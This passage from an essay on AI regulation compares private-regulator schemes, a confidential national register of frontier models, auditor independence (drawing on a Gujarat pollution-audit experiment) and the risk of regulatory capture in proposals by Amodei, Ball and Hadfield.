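Governments often lack people who understand a new technology, and they are slow to write rules for it. Amodei also describes politics as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Other industries have relied partly on private inspectors. American insurers began paying for laboratory tests of electrical equipment in the 1890s, and private societies have certified ships for much longer.

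Ball wants the government to authorise several private bodies to set standards for frontier developers and check compliance. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so that people could learn which approach worked best. The offer appeals most to companies that fear lawsuits, so a reckless developer with few assets to lose might stay out.

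*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes compulsory private regulation. The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one. If a regulator's clients kept causing harm, the government could take away its licence. The FRONTIER Act would also license private organisations, but only to check on developers' safety plans.

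Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would start with something simpler, a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check a worker's right to work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to sell in the country. Officials could also quickly stop businesses from using a dangerous model by suspending its registration, though the penalties would do little to deter criminals who had downloaded a copy.

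Competition between private regulators could make them lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against competition lowering standards, and the threat of licence removal in Hadfield's proposal serves the same purpose. But if the harm is rare and catastrophic, the government may have no bad results to act on until it is too late.

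A better safeguard is to stop companies from choosing their own inspectors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For one group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is far easier than judging an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the result counts against the Illinois law, which lets developers hire their own auditors.

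### Regulatory capture

Any of these institutions could end up serving the companies it oversees, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan. In posts quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word, because big business does not need to capture rules it created.

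Sacks is right that fixed costs are harder on small companies. But the waiting period, the most unusual part of Amodei's plan, would apply to frontier models that help build other frontier models, so a business adapting a small model to answer its customers would not have to wait. The waiting period would also slow market leaders first, which makes it an odd way for them to protect themselves. Audits and risk assessments would be a larger burden on small companies if Congress applied them widely, but revenue thresholds like those in the state laws can prevent that.

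Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. They are right about the danger, and that makes Sacks's objection harder to answer. If Congress exempted small developers, it would miss the risk the advocates describe, but if it included them, they would bear the costs Sacks describes. Congress could ask less of small developers, for example a short entry in Hadfield's register and a specific test for help with biological weapons, and reserve waiting periods and on-site evaluators for the few developers at the frontier.

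Constantin reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Liability would spare a careful start-up the paperwork, but it would do little to deter one with few assets, and compensation would come only after the harm. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which is the more convincing position for catastrophic risks because no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

A regulator can also become dependent on companies even if no one has bad intentions. Hadfield points out that governments know little about the most advanced models beyond what developers choose to tell them. Outsiders can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot do that with a model that stays on a company's servers. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason, and some of what those engineers knew about the 737 MAX never reached the agency. An AI regulator would have to hire from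 the companies, and some of its staff would hope to return for several times the pay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei himself warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei's motives matter less than who controls the evaluators. Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could ask them to leave. A law that gave evaluators a right of access and paid them from a common fund would remove that power.
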